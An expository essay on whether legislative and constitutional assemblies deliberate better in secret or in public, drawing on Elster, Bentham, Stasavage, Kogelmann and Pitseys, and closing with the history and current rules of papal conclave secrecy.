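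Slavery is Elster's best example of bargaining. The southern delegates at Philadelphia hardly tried to show that slavery was right. They threatened to leave the Union and pointed out that the southern states might refuse to ratify. Elster suspects they would have had to be more restrained if the public had been listening. By contrast, he finds in the records of the French Assembly that speakers always appealed to the public interest.

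Elster argues that appeals to principle have an effect even when they are insincere, as some of the French speakers' may have been. He calls this the "civilising force of hypocrisy". Suppose rich deputies want a tax cut for the rich and must defend it as good for the country. If the principle they choose matches their own interest exactly, nobody will believe them. They do better to propose a cut that also helps some poorer taxpayers, which means giving up part of what they wanted. On average, Elster argues, this makes the results fairer than bargaining, in which the powerful can use their full strength.

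Arguing in public also has drawbacks. Speakers find it hard to retreat, as Madison said, and their rivals are tempted to show even more devotion to the cause. *Posturing*, or taking a rigid position to impress an audience even when this makes agreement harder, can leave both sides stuck in positions they first took as tactics. Elster says the French debates are full of such overbidding.

In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre persuaded the Assembly to bar its members from sitting in the next legislature. The historian François Furet has called this populist overbidding with disastrous results, since the new body met without any of the Assembly's experienced members. Elster, who uses the episode as an example, considers it a reasonable precaution, because members who hoped to sit in the next legislature had a motive to give it too much power in the constitution.

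He ranks the possible combinations as follows.

| | Arguing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Closed debate | Best | Second or third |
| Open debate | Second or third | Worst |

Ideally an assembly would argue behind closed doors, but closed doors encourage bargaining, so in practice the choice tends to be between closed bargaining and open argument. Elster declines to say which is better in general. In the 1995 essay he recommends combining secret committees with public full sessions, and cites the drafting of Spain's 1978 constitution as perhaps the nearest to a good balance. He thinks the Philadelphia convention was too secret and the Paris assembly too public.

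### How much the comparison can bear

Elster acknowledges that he treats the differences between the assemblies as if their settings had produced them, and that this is not a complete account. At least four other differences could explain much of the contrast.

Ferejohn observes that the French Assembly was entitled to make final decisions, while the American convention could only propose. Closed doors were less risky for the Americans because their proposal still had to be ratified. France had no such step. The king claimed a right to refuse the constitution, but he was hardly free to do so when he accepted it in September 1791. Watching the debate was therefore the public's main chance to influence the result. The lack of ratification also made intimidation more worthwhile, since a crowd could change the law by changing a vote in the Assembly.

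The Assembly's size also mattered. The Philadelphia convention had fifty-five delegates, often with fewer present, while more than a thousand deputies answered the Assembly's roll calls in September 1789. A passionate speech that would sound absurd to thirty colleagues may be the only way to hold the attention of a thousand, even without a gallery.

Violence was also much closer in France. In July 1789 the king moved troops towards Versailles, and the Assembly asked him to remove them. He offered instead to move the deputies to Noyon or Soissons, but according to Elster the Assembly could not accept because it would have lost the protection of the Paris crowd. The next day the crowd stormed the Bastille, a royal fortress, and the king agreed to withdraw the troops. During the standoff Mirabeau, the Assembly's most famous orator, warned that soldiers might forget their orders and remember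 that they were men. This was a threat presented as a prediction, so an audience does not prevent bargaining by threat. Delegates in Philadelphia also made threats during the quarrel over the Senate, when they spoke of foreign allies and the sword, but no army stood outside. Elster recommends keeping constitutional assemblies away from capitals and soldiers, which suggests that he does not blame publicity alone.

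The two assemblies also represented different interests. The Americans voted as states, and a state delegation can trade one clause for another and deliver its vote. French deputies voted one by one, with no organised parties to enforce a deal. When a bargain did come within reach, the negotiators met in private. Late in August 1789 three radical leaders, Barnave, Duport and Alexandre Lameth, offered Mounier both his second chamber and his absolute veto. In return the king would give up the right to dissolve the legislature, the upper house could only delay bills, and conventions would meet periodically to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying it was wrong to make concessions on a matter of principle. He may also have doubted that the three could deliver the votes, and some historians think he simply expected to win. The offer suggests that the leaders were much more flexible in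 private than the public quarrel implied.

Some of the difference in tone between the Philadelphia and Paris debates may come from the records. The members' notes from Philadelphia condense each speech to its argument. For Paris, historians rely heavily on a nineteenth-century collection of press reports and speeches, many of which the speakers had prepared for print.

The French Assembly could also debate well in front of an audience. Blanc, in *Le poids des arguments dans les assemblées constitutionnelles*, examines its debate in May 1790 over who should have the power to declare war. Britain and Spain were close to fighting, and France had treaty obligations to Spain. The Assembly dealt with the emergency separately and postponed the constitutional question for a week. Some deputies wanted to give the power to the legislature, others to the king. Mirabeau proposed that the king could take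 the initiative but could not declare war without the Assembly's consent. Pamphleteers accused him of treason, but he answered his opponent Barnave point by point and won. Blanc concludes that Mirabeau succeeded largely because his scheme was better justified, and that the Assembly had ways of keeping its distance from events, including committees that prepared texts for the full sessions. He also disputes the common view that doing constitutional and legislative work in one body confused the deputies.

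This debate weakens any claim that galleries make compromise impossible. It cannot show that good arguments usually win in public, because Blanc chose a single episode and relies partly on his own judgement of how strong the arguments were.

The assemblies at Philadelphia and in France differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of secrecy. Still, the two cases show that members can change their minds and strike bargains in private, as delegates did at Philadelphia, and give way to threats in public, as some French deputies did. Estimating how often either happens would require the same members to decide similar questions under different rules. The French Chamber of Deputies came close to this for votes between 1814 and 1845, when it often voted by standing but used a secret ballot to approve a whole bill. According to Coniez, the deputy Odilon Barrot complained that the Chamber sometimes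 passed every article in public and then rejected the whole bill in secret. Barrot blamed treachery, and some deputies probably did vote differently once nobody could see them. But a different majority may have supported each article, in which case the bill could fail without anyone changing sides.

### What the public gained

Because the Assembly debated in public, the French could learn at the time why each clause was adopted and who had opposed it, which Americans could not learn about their own Constitution until long after ratification. In July 1789 the public's attachment to the Assembly also protected it from the king's troops. Deputies' attempts to outbid one another sometimes helped reform. On the night of 4 August, nobles and clergymen stood up one after another to renounce feudal dues and other privileges, in a session that radical deputies had planned beforehand in a private club.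 Ordinary bargaining might have preserved many more of these privileges.

After Robespierre's rule barred every member from the next legislature, voters could no longer use a deputy's record to decide whether to re-elect him. Deputies still faced penalties for their votes, but these were irregular and sometimes brutal. Coniez mentions the deputy Pierre Nogaret, whose vote in favour of General Lafayette led to his arrest in 1792. In 1795, after the Terror, the French legislature made its roll calls secret and limited spectators to half the number of deputies.

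The liberal politician Prosper Duvergier de Hauranne reopened the question in 1843. He argued that a deputy may vote as he likes but voters have a right to know how he voted, and that secret ballots would not have stopped the violence of the 1790s. In a secret ballot, the Chamber rejected his proposal for public votes by 201 to 193. It adopted a compromise in 1845, when journalists and some deputies were already publishing unofficial voting lists.

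The galleries also did not learn everything that mattered. Spectators could judge Mirabeau's arguments when he defended his compromise on war in May 1790, but they did not know that he had recently agreed to advise the king secretly for pay. Proof came to light in November 1792, more than a year after his death, in papers from an iron chest hidden in the royal palace.

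## The scholarly argument over whether closed doors improve debate

The English jurist and philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote the fullest early defence of open debate in the same years as the Paris assembly. It appears in *An Essay on Political Tactics* (in *Works of Jeremy Bentham*), a manual of procedure for legislatures that he wrote with the British Parliament and the French National Assembly in mind. Bentham thought publicity keeps members to their duty, gives people confidence in the laws, shows rulers what the ruled want, lets electors make informed choices, and brings the assembly useful information from outside.

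His point about duty is an early statement of the *discipline effect*, in which members prepare better because they expect others to judge them. The argument has four premises, and later writers have attacked different ones.

1. Members of an assembly have private interests that can conflict with the public's, and enough power to act on them.
2. Members behave better when people whose approval they need can see what they do.
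3. The public judges well enough that trying to please it improves decisions.
4. Other checks, such as elections, work badly when the public does not know what happened.

Most defenders of closed doors accept that representatives have interests of their own and that an audience changes their behaviour, but they doubt the third premise, about the public's judgement. Bentham expected this objection. He observed that some people ignore politics, others borrow their opinions, and a few judge for themselves from the evidence. He argued that secrecy does not stop uninformed people from judging, and that it takes the evidence away from the few whose opinions the others borrow.

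Bentham would suspend publicity when it would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly, or punish the guilty too severely. None of these exceptions covers a committee that wants privacy so its members can bargain.

A contributor to the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) restates the fourth premise, arguing that people cannot hold officials to account if they do not know what the officials are doing and why. But an assembly could publish its reasons and keep its debates closed, so this premise alone does not require open debates.

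### Publicity as a test of reasons

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". The political theorist John Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, classes this as a hypothetical test, because the person applying it only has to imagine announcing the maxim. For example, a ruler who means to break a treaty as soon as it suits him cannot say so beforehand, because nobody would sign. Kant takes this as a sign that the plan is unjust.

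A cabinet could apply Kant's publicity test in private. The test has two well-known weaknesses. Kant himself saw that a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway, so passing the test does not prove that a plan is just. The test also seems to condemn harmless secrets, since announcing the date of a surprise tax inspection would defeat its purpose. The usual reply is that inspectors can announce that they make surprise inspections and keep only the dates secret.

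The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson develop that reply. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) they call for actual publicity, in which officials state their reasons in public, because citizens can then consent to laws knowingly, learn from their opponents, and correct mistakes. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) Thompson considers policies that would fail if everyone knew about them, but that citizens cannot judge without knowing about them. He suggests publishing the general policy in advance or the particulars afterwards, and insists that citizens should be able to debate openly which secrets they will allow.

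Elster claims, in writing about the Paris assembly, that an audience makes even hypocrites offer reasons others could share. Pitseys doubts that audiences have this effect everywhere. In Belgium, Dutch speakers and French speakers have separate newspapers, television channels and commentators, so a politician can defend a plan to his own community as serving the public interest and never hear from the community that would lose by it. If Pitseys is right, an audience has Elster's effect only when it includes the people who stand to lose.

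### Three motives for closing the doors

Ferejohn calls the first motive he gives for closed debate "collegial". It includes Madison's point that members should be free to change their minds, and also a strategic one. A member who takes a rigid position in public gains an advantage over her colleagues, because they know she cannot easily retreat. If every member does this, they may all end up with a worse result than if none had.

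Pitseys cites some support for this motive. The psychologists Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun found that voting by a show of hands locks people into their positions more than a secret ballot does. But the other members of the group can see the hands, so closing the doors to outsiders would not remove this pressure. He also cites a 1997 case about the secrecy of White House advice, in which a US appeals court reasoned that advisers will avoid novel ideas if they must answer in public for every proposal the president considered and rejected.

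The anti-corruption motive for secrecy is to protect members from threats and bribes. Moderates faced such threats in the French Revolution, and Ferejohn expects bribes to lose their appeal when the briber cannot easily watch the member he has paid.

Ferejohn's third motive, which he calls "don't try this at home!", is that outsiders might misjudge the matter. The subject may be too technical, as with interest rates, or too dangerous to discuss openly, as with national security. Of his motives, this one most directly contradicts Bentham's premise about public judgement. It is also awkward for a democracy, because the people who supposedly cannot judge the debate will elect the assembly's next members.

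Ferejohn thinks all three motives suit courts better than elected legislatures. Courts mostly apply laws, but a legislature must also listen to complaints and show that it has heard them. Constituents may reasonably want to see their representative press their case and not trade it away. Secrecy denies them information they need when deciding whether to re-elect her. Ferejohn counts this among the *agency costs* of secrecy, the losses people bear when they cannot supervise someone acting for them. Anyone who wants closed doors in a legislature therefore has to explain why unsupervised representatives would do better, or what else would control them. Ferejohn doubts that members of a rival party would expose misconduct, because committee members deal with one another for years and have reasons to keep each other's secrets.

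### Narrow reasons in private and shallow reasons in public

The political theorist Simone Chambers argues in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that closed and public settings each produce their own kind of bad reasoning. Behind closed doors, people can rely on private reason, meaning arguments from narrow interests that they could not defend to everyone affected. In front of a crowd, they are tempted into what she calls plebiscitary reason, meaning arguments that invoke the common good but may "become shallow, poorly reasoned, or appeal to the worst that we have in common".

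Suppose a cabinet is deciding whether to close a small hospital. In private, a minister might argue for keeping it open because the party would otherwise lose a parliamentary seat. In public, he might promise that no hospital will ever close while he is in office. The promise passes Elster's test, since it mentions nobody's private advantage. But neither argument addresses whether patients would be safer at a larger hospital twenty miles away.

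Chambers also separates two benefits of publicity. The democratic benefit is a check on whether a policy serves the public. She thinks officials can often get this check in secret by imagining how the public would respond, much as Kant proposed. The Socratic benefit is a check on whether the best available reasons support the policy. She thinks secret bodies often lack this check, and a likely explanation is that people seldom find the weak point in their own reasoning without an opponent. If so, the quality of a closed debate depends heavily on who is in the room.

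### Stasavage's model of posturing

In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage uses a bargaining model to ask when voters should want their representatives to negotiate in public. Voters in the model cannot be sure whether their representative is loyal or secretly favours other interests. Public talks make it harder for a disloyal representative to betray them. But they also give a loyal one a reason to posture, taking a hard line to convince voters that she is on their side, which makes the talks more likely to fail.

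Here is a simplified example of this argument, with invented numbers. Two towns each send a representative to negotiate a shared flood barrier that would be worth 100 points to them in total. Each representative can compromise or stand firm. If the talks succeed and only one stood firm, her town gets 60 points and the other gets 40. If both or neither stood firm, a successful deal splits the points equally. If the talks fail, neither town gets anything.

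| What the representatives do | Chance that talks fail | Expected benefit to each town |
|---|---|---|
| Both compromise | 0% | 50 |
| One stands firm | 30% | 42 for the firm one's town, 28 for the other |
| Both stand firm | 60% | 20 |

A representative who stands firm gets their own town 8 points fewer whatever the other representative does, either 42 instead of 50 or 20 instead of 28. A loyal representative therefore compromises when nobody is watching.

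A town's representative secretly works for the building contractor. Behind closed doors, he slips terms into the contract that take 40 of the 50 points due to the town. He cannot do this in front of spectators, so he compromises when they are present. He never stands firm, because the contractor earns nothing if the talks fail.

Now suppose that voters can watch, and that they think there is a 25 per cent chance their representative is disloyal. Her chance of re-election equals their confidence in her, and she values re-election at 40 points. If she compromises as a disloyal representative would, their confidence stays at 75 per cent. If she stands firm, it rises to 100 per cent, because the contractor's agent would never take that risk. The extra 25 per cent chance of re-election is worth 10 points to her, more than the 8 points her town loses, so she stands firm, and her loyal counterpart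 does the same. Once voters expect this, they take any compromise as evidence of disloyalty.

| Chance that a representative is disloyal | Expected benefit to each town, closed doors | Expected benefit to each town, open doors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 50 |
| 25% | 40 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 |

When the chance of disloyalty is 10 per cent, standing firm would gain the representative only 4 points, so she compromises in public too, and the only effect of open doors is to prevent theft. At 25 per cent, posturing in public loses more value than theft would have. At 50 per cent, closed doors allow so much theft that open talks are better even with the posturing. In this example, open doors lower the value of the deal when the chance of disloyalty is between 20 per cent and about 43 per cent.

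This result depends on the assumptions. If firmness never made talks fail, closed doors would have no advantage at any level of trust. If voters saw every compromise as betrayal, even a widely trusted representative would have to posture. Still, the example shows why neither side can expect one rule to suit every assembly.

In *Polarization and Publicity* (2007), Stasavage adds that representatives trying to prove their loyalty may ignore what they privately know about a policy's merits. Their constituents then learn less from the debate than they would from sincere speakers, which weakens Bentham's claim that publicity informs electors.

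### Kogelmann's proposal

Bentham wanted citizens to vote by secret ballot so that nobody could bribe or threaten them, but he wanted legislators to vote openly so that constituents could put pressure on them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The American philosopher Brian Kogelmann rejects this distinction in *Secret Government*, the book under review, noting that legislators face bribes and threats too. He proposes telling the public which bills passed and by how many votes, but not how any member voted. Much of the debate, especially detailed committee work, would take place behind closed doors.

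Kogelmann's case begins with political equality. He thinks it is acceptable for people to have unequal influence over decisions because of their desire to take part, the quality of their arguments, their expertise, or their unique position to speak for a cause, but not because of their wealth. Studies of how money affects final votes reach mixed results, but he cites stronger evidence of its influence in committees, where a donor can get a friendly member to add an amendment or keep a bill from reaching a vote. Courts don't enforce these exchanges, so they depend on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly and on the donor being able to see whether the member has delivered. Kogelmann argues that if members acted in secret, donors would stop paying for actions they could not observe.

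He makes a similar argument about subsidies. Corn growers gain a lot from a corn subsidy and watch Congress closely, while an ordinary taxpayer loses a dollar or two a year and does not watch. He thinks getting taxpayers to watch is hopeless, so it is better to leave the growers equally uninformed. The reviewer, who favours the proposal, adds that secrecy would also weaken threats, because an interest group would not know which member to attack with hostile advertisements.

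Kogelmann (2021, ch. 3), in *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, defends closed doors only with two further conditions, one on how the body answers to outsiders and one on how its members are chosen. He wants members to publish statements that explain, justify and criticise the body's decision, as supporters of the US Constitution did in the *Federalist* essays. Citing research on the US Federal Reserve's policy committee, he rejects releasing transcripts after a delay because he thinks this revives the fears that closed doors remove. He wants members chosen by proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. Every sizeable group would then have someone in the room, unlike at the Philadelphia convention, where enslaved people, women and people without property had no one.

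If members deliberated in secret, voters could not check whether a member had kept her promises. Kogelmann accepts this loss, drawing on a classification by the American political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Voters can choose a representative for her promises, judge her by whether their lives have improved, or pick someone whose background and convictions already suit them. Only choosing by promises requires a record of what she did in office, and he thinks it encourages politicians to support popular policies they know are bad.

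### Objections to the proposal

Secret votes would not hide everything a donor wants to know. A corn grower who has paid for an amendment can check whether it is in the finished bill. He could also offer money to every committee member if the amendment passes, without knowing how anyone voted. And a member who was present at a closed debate can tell him which of her colleagues spoke up for corn. Kogelmann's measures would probably make influence more expensive and less certain, but they would not end it.

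The taxpayer could read the finished bill too, but she would find it much harder to use. Suppose she voted for a small party that opposed the subsidy, and the committee approved it anyway. If her party's representative says publicly that he fought hard against it, the secret vote leaves her unable to tell whether he did. Kogelmann concedes that members could falsely claim to have considered a view they had ignored, and he relies on proportional representation to make up for this. But having a representative on the committee helps her only if he acts for her, which she can no longer check.

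In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the idea that publicity makes people argue in a more public-spirited way. He examined how business lobbyists address officials in private, using interviews with lobbyists and letters to the European Commission, the EU's executive. He found little support for the idea, since lobbyists also appealed to the public interest in private.

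Naurin's findings weaken Elster's expectation that people behind closed doors will trade threats and promises instead of arguing. They offer less support for Kogelmann, because the lobbyists had access to officials and used it out of public view. His measures would have to keep both lobbyists and the public out of the room. The evidence also concerns the reasons lobbyists gave, which can be good even when the policy they support is bad.

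Pitseys argues that the faults people blame on publicity also occur in private. He worked as an adviser during Belgium's constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011, when the country went more than five hundred days without a new government. He agrees that secrecy helped. The negotiators tried out borderline readings of the constitution that they could not have aired in public, on the understanding that everyone would forget failed proposals.

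But they also conformed to one another. Before the talks, four of the eight parties had wanted to elect between a tenth and a quarter of federal representatives from a single nationwide district, so that politicians would have to seek votes from both language communities. Newspapers had discussed the idea at length, and none of the other four parties had explicitly rejected it. In the talks, the negotiators dropped it without discussion. According to Pitseys, a negotiator could end the matter by saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists. When supporters of the idea began a sentence with "my party wants", the others understood that they would not insist. The members with the highest standing decided which proposals were worth discussing, so the negotiators had to please one another.

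Meanwhile, outsiders debated a proposal that had already been abandoned. They read that the mood was terrible when it was at its best, or the other way round. Leaks were constant, so the secrecy was never complete. Some negotiators received copies of a document with small differences, such as a spelling mistake, so that the organisers could trace leaks. Pitseys thinks such leaks give the public enough information to become suspicious but too little to become confident.

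This is one participant's account of a single negotiation, and he admits that he cannot show that public talks would have gone better. He also accepts that public pressure makes mutual concessions harder. His main objection concerns who defines the "better decisions" that closed debate is said to produce, since reasonable people disagree about what makes a decision better. If the negotiators settle the definition in private, they judge their own work by a standard nobody else has examined. Kogelmann could reply that the public might debate and adopt the rules of secrecy beforehand, as Thompson proposes. Pitseys answers that people outside the room still could not tell whether the negotiators were following those rules.

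### Publishing the reasons without the debate

Mansbridge takes a position between the two sides. In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009), she argues that voters often do best by choosing representatives who already share their aims and then supervising them lightly. She thinks such representatives should be transparent about their rationale, meaning the decision, the facts behind it and the reasons for it, but need not be transparent about the process. A committee could therefore discuss a matter privately and then explain its conclusion.

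Appeal courts already combine public argument with private deliberation. Lawyers for both sides argue in open court, and outsiders may submit written arguments. The judges then confer alone and publish an opinion that sets out the facts, the rule and the reasoning. Judges who disagree can publish a dissent. The losing lawyers can look for errors in the opinion without knowing which judge wavered or who proposed a bad argument and dropped it. A higher court can reverse the decision if the reasoning fails. Later courts may have to follow that reasoning in cases the judges never thought about, which gives the judges a motive to choose it carefully.

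Pitseys says that the arguments negotiators report may differ from those they consider important, and a court's published reasons may likewise not be the real ones. For a court this is less serious than it sounds. A judge who decides from prejudice but writes a sound opinion has wronged the loser, but the law still supports the decision. If the opinion is unsound, someone can attack it. This protection depends on an opponent with a motive to find errors, a shared body of law to measure them against, and a higher authority able to act on them.

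Legislators may support a bill for different reasons and so have no common rationale to publish. When the Philadelphia delegates gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, some thought it right and others thought the convention would collapse without it. An honest official statement would have had to include both reasons, and opponents of the constitution would have quoted it. Publishing reasons therefore suits decisions that members reach by argument better than those they reach by bargaining, where the case for closed doors is strongest.

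Mansbridge's arrangement also reduces what outsiders have to read. This would matter most for a fast body, since citizens could read a twenty-page statement of its reasons in an evening. They would still need a way to find facts the statement left out, and the full record would be the obvious place to look.

Another compromise is to hold both open and secret votes. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2015) argues in *Open-Secret Voting* that an assembly can combine the two, and that the second vote gives it something like a second opinion. Suppose a committee of nine approves a plan by seven to two in an open vote and then rejects it by five to four in a secret one. At least three members have changed sides, and the committee knows that something other than the merits has affected one of the votes, but not which one. Members may have been hiding honest doubts in the open vote, or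 the secret ballot may have freed them to serve a private interest.

### What evidence would settle it

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could in principle establish. The most useful evidence would come from comparing an assembly that opened or closed its doors for reasons unrelated to its debates with a similar assembly whose rules stayed the same. Researchers would need to know how often members changed their minds, how often talks failed, and how the decisions turned out years later. Measuring how polite or public-spirited the speeches were would not be enough, because the crowd-pleasing minister Chambers describes would score well on both.

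Each theory can also be tested. If Stasavage is right, opening debate to the public should do the most harm where voters have moderate doubts about their representatives and failed talks are costly. If Kogelmann is right, donors should spend less on committee members after votes become secret, and subsidies for small, well-organised groups should shrink. If closed debate improves reasoning, members should mention more objections to their own proposals behind closed doors. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, whom Pitseys cites, found that people who must justify themselves to an audience think more carefully when they do not know what the audience believes. An audience may therefore improve debate when voters are undecided, but encourage the conformity effect when they have made up their minds.

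The evidence is likely to be biased in favour of closed doors, however. Anyone can watch members posture in an open chamber and count the bills that fail, but a corrupt bargain in a closed room may never come to light. To correct for this, researchers would need full records of closed debates, released once the members could no longer benefit from hiding anything.

Evidence could not settle all of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how much weight philosophical arguments about publicity should give to empirical claims. Such claims matter a good deal for Kogelmann and for Stasavage's voters. Pitseys would still object to a closed assembly that reliably made better decisions if only the people inside could say what "better" meant.

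## The papal conclave, where the record stays sealed

Researchers cannot get a full record of the debate in a papal conclave. The cardinals meet behind locked doors to elect a pope, vote by secret ballot, burn the ballots and swear to keep silent for life. They announce the winner without giving reasons. Nobody outside the conclave ratifies the choice, and under church law, nobody can remove a pope against his will.

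The historian Miles Pattenden argues in *Cultures of Secrecy in the Early Modern Papal Conclave* that secrecy in these elections combines two protections. Isolation cuts the electors off from the rest of the world, while anonymity hides how each of them votes. Isolation goes further than closed debate because it also stops messages from coming in. Popes made isolation compulsory in 1274 and anonymity only in 1621 and 1622, and different people wanted each.

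### Locking the cardinals in

For roughly the first thousand years, Romans chose their bishop in public. When Fabian became pope in 236, the people shouted that he was worthy and put him on the bishop's seat. By the seventh century the clergy dominated the decision, but the laity could still reject their choice.

Reformers in the eleventh century ended this arrangement. They held that the pope, as Christ's representative, ranked above every earthly ruler, so he could not owe his office to a crowd or an emperor. In 1059 Nicholas II reserved the election to the clergy of Rome, and in 1122 the emperor gave up his right to intervene. The electors now met alone, so cardinals who disagreed in private could claim afterwards that they had all agreed. This helped them because people took unanimity as a sign that God had chosen the pope.

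In 1179 Alexander III ruled that a candidate needed two thirds of the votes. The rule ended disputes over who had won, but it also made winning much harder, and ordinary people sometimes lost patience. When Gregory IX died in 1241, the Romans urgently needed a new pope to negotiate an end to the emperor's siege. The city's senator locked the cardinals in a dilapidated building and threatened to dig up Gregory's body and display it if they did not hurry.

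The longest delay lasted from 1268 to 1271. The cardinals eventually chose Gregory X, who was not a cardinal, and in 1274 he turned the laity's improvised methods into law. The law required the cardinals to stay in a locked room without outside contact. Their food became plainer over time, and after nine days they received only bread, wine and water. The word "conclave" comes from the Latin for "with a key".

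The cardinals had wanted isolation so that outsiders could not choose the pope for them. Gregory's rules kept that protection but also used hunger to push the cardinals towards a decision, as outsiders wanted, without favouring any candidate.

Outsiders did get through to the conclave of 1378. The papal court had recently returned to Rome after decades in Avignon, and a crowd demanded a Roman pope, or at least an Italian one. The cardinals elected an Italian, Urban VI. Within months most of them had left Rome, declared that they had voted out of fear, and elected a rival. The Great Schism that followed lasted until 1417.

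Pattenden describes the schism as a painful reminder of how much isolation mattered. It also exposed a weakness of closed elections, because there was no neutral record to settle whether the cardinals had been too frightened to refuse. They were the main witnesses to their own fear, and they had a motive to exaggerate it because they had soon come to dislike Urban.

The cardinals' isolation broke down in the sixteenth century. By then popes governed a large state in central Italy, and France and Spain competed to influence the choice of pope. In the conclave of 1549 to 1550, the cardinals shared their quarters with about 350 other people, including French and Spanish agents. People allowed to leave carried letters out in their boots, and others cut holes in the walls to talk through. Officials spent hours searching the food for notes, which might be hidden in a loaf or a pastry. Cardinal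 Farnese complained to the French king that "the place that should be secret is public".

In Rome's main squares, brokers shouted odds on the candidates and gave their customers printed slips. Romans were shocked by reports that the cardinals themselves were betting mules, perfumed gloves and money. The leaks reached ordinary Romans as rumours and odds, while foreign rulers got regular reports and could send instructions back.

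### Hiding each cardinal's vote

Gregory X's rules of 1274 did not specify how the cardinals should vote. Well into the sixteenth century they sometimes voted aloud, sometimes wrote ballots, and sometimes knelt before the man they had agreed on. In the first of the two elections of 1503, each ballot had the voter's name on it. Many people thought that electors had to influence one another openly to reach a unanimous decision. Accusations of vote-buying in the second election of 1503 discredited secret ballots for a time.

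Fear of the next pope gradually persuaded the cardinals to vote in secret. In 1513 Francesco Soderini proposed a secret ballot, apparently because he expected his rival Giovanni de' Medici to win an open one. The proposal failed and Medici became Leo X. After Leo died, Soderini tried again, and the cardinals agreed by 24 votes to 13. By then they had good reason to worry, since Leo had had a cardinal executed in 1517. Pius IV later had another executed, in 1561.

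Paul IV gave the cardinals a further reason for secrecy. In 1557 he arrested Cardinal Giovanni Morone on suspicion of heresy, and in 1559 he forbade the cardinals to consider any candidate who had ever been suspected of it. Many of them had voted for Morone in earlier conclaves and could now become suspects themselves. Even a vote for the winner was no longer safe, because a later pope might decide that the winner had been a heretic.

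Other cardinals wanted to escape pressure from foreign kings. In the early 1590s Philip II of Spain ordered his supporters among the cardinals to block any candidate not on his list of seven, which made even some of those supporters uneasy. A secret ballot would keep a king from learning whether cardinals had obeyed him, much as Kogelmann hopes it would frustrate donors today. People who had once associated secret ballots with bribery now saw them as a protection against it.

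Gregory XV's reforms of 1621 and 1622 made secret ballots compulsory. A cardinal could identify his ballot with a number, a motto and an emblem instead of his name. Officials kept a tally of every round, and for the winning round they also recorded the voters' marks. Pattenden doubts that this was fully secure. A cardinal could add a second vote after the first count, and someone who knew the factions well might have worked out from the record who had held out against the winner. He thinks the reform gave the cardinals plausible deniability, which was apparently enough, because popes stopped quarrelling with them over how they had voted.

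Conclaves then became longer. The longest of the sixteenth century took 113 days, while those of 1691 and 1740 took 151 and 180. Anonymity probably contributed, because the cardinals found it harder to learn whom their colleagues would accept, but it was not the only cause. Gregory XV also confirmed a limit of two ballots a day.

### The rules today

*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) is the law that still governs the election. Benedict XVI amended it in 2007 and 2013. The Holy See Press Office's *Motu Proprio* list of decrees by the current pope, Leo XIV, includes none with a title that indicates a change to it.

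The cardinals must swear secrecy twice, at the meetings before the election and again in the Sistine Chapel, where they vote (paragraphs 12 and 53). The second oath binds them during the election and afterwards, unless the new pope explicitly releases them. Under paragraphs 56 and 57, they may not telephone or write to outsiders, read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. Paragraphs 51 and 55 require officials to have technicians search the chapel for hidden recording equipment, and paragraph 61 bans anyone from bringing any in. John Paul II wrote that this ban was meant to protect the cardinals from other people's indiscretion and from threats to their independence.

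Other paragraphs protect the voters' anonymity. Under paragraph 65, each cardinal writes his candidate's name, as far as possible, in handwriting that nobody can recognise as his. Under paragraph 70, officials burn the ballots before the cardinals leave the chapel, and under paragraph 71 the cardinals must hand in their notes for burning too. The camerlengo, a senior cardinal, then prepares a statement of each voting session's result and gives it to the new pope. It goes into an archive in a sealed envelope, which nobody may open without a pope's explicit permission. The statement would show how many votes each candidate received, but not who cast them.

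Four of the amendments changed these rules considerably.

| Paragraph | Rule of 1996 | Rule since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | The cardinals wait at least fifteen full days before starting | They may start sooner if all the electors have arrived |
| 48 | The next pope decides how to punish staff who break their oath of secrecy | Staff who break it incur automatic excommunication |
| 62 | The winner needs two thirds of the electors present, with an extra vote if their number does not divide by three | The winner needs at least two thirds of the electors present and voting |
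| 75 | After a long deadlock, most of the electors can agree to let a simple majority decide | The two leading candidates go to a run-off, in which neither may vote and the winner still needs two thirds |

Paragraph 75 matters most. If 67 of 133 electors supported one candidate, the 1996 rule would let them wait through more than thirty ballots, vote to change the threshold, and elect him without persuading anyone else. Their opponents would know this from the first day. *De Aliquibus Mutationibus in Normis de Electione Romani Pontificis* (Benedict XVI, 2007) restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) kept it for the run-off. Because the two candidates in the run-off cannot vote, the winner would need 88 of the remaining 131 votes, so the bloc of 67 would have to find a candidate whom many others could accept. But 44 determined cardinals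 could block an election indefinitely.

The conclave's rules set a harsher penalty for talking for the staff than for the cardinals, who know the most about the voting. McCarthy (2013) reported for Vatican Radio that ushers, technicians and secretaries would now face automatic excommunication. Paragraph 58 of the 1996 constitution already threatened staff with this penalty, so Benedict mainly brought the wording of their oath into line with it. Paragraphs 59 and 60, which forbid the cardinals to reveal what happened, mention no such penalty and appeal to their consciences.

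John Paul II also treated breaches of procedure differently from vote buying. Under paragraph 76, an election that breaks the prescribed procedure is void without any declaration. Under paragraph 78, those guilty of buying votes are excommunicated, but the election remains valid. Julius II, elected in 1503, had declared bought elections void, but later popes reversed this. John Paul II explained that he wanted to prevent challenges to an election on these grounds. This makes some sense, because every cardinal in the chapel can see whether the others are following the procedure, whereas a losing faction could allege bribery for years without anyone being able to disprove it. But it also means that a pope could keep an office that his supporters had bought for him.

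### Checks that end when the doors open

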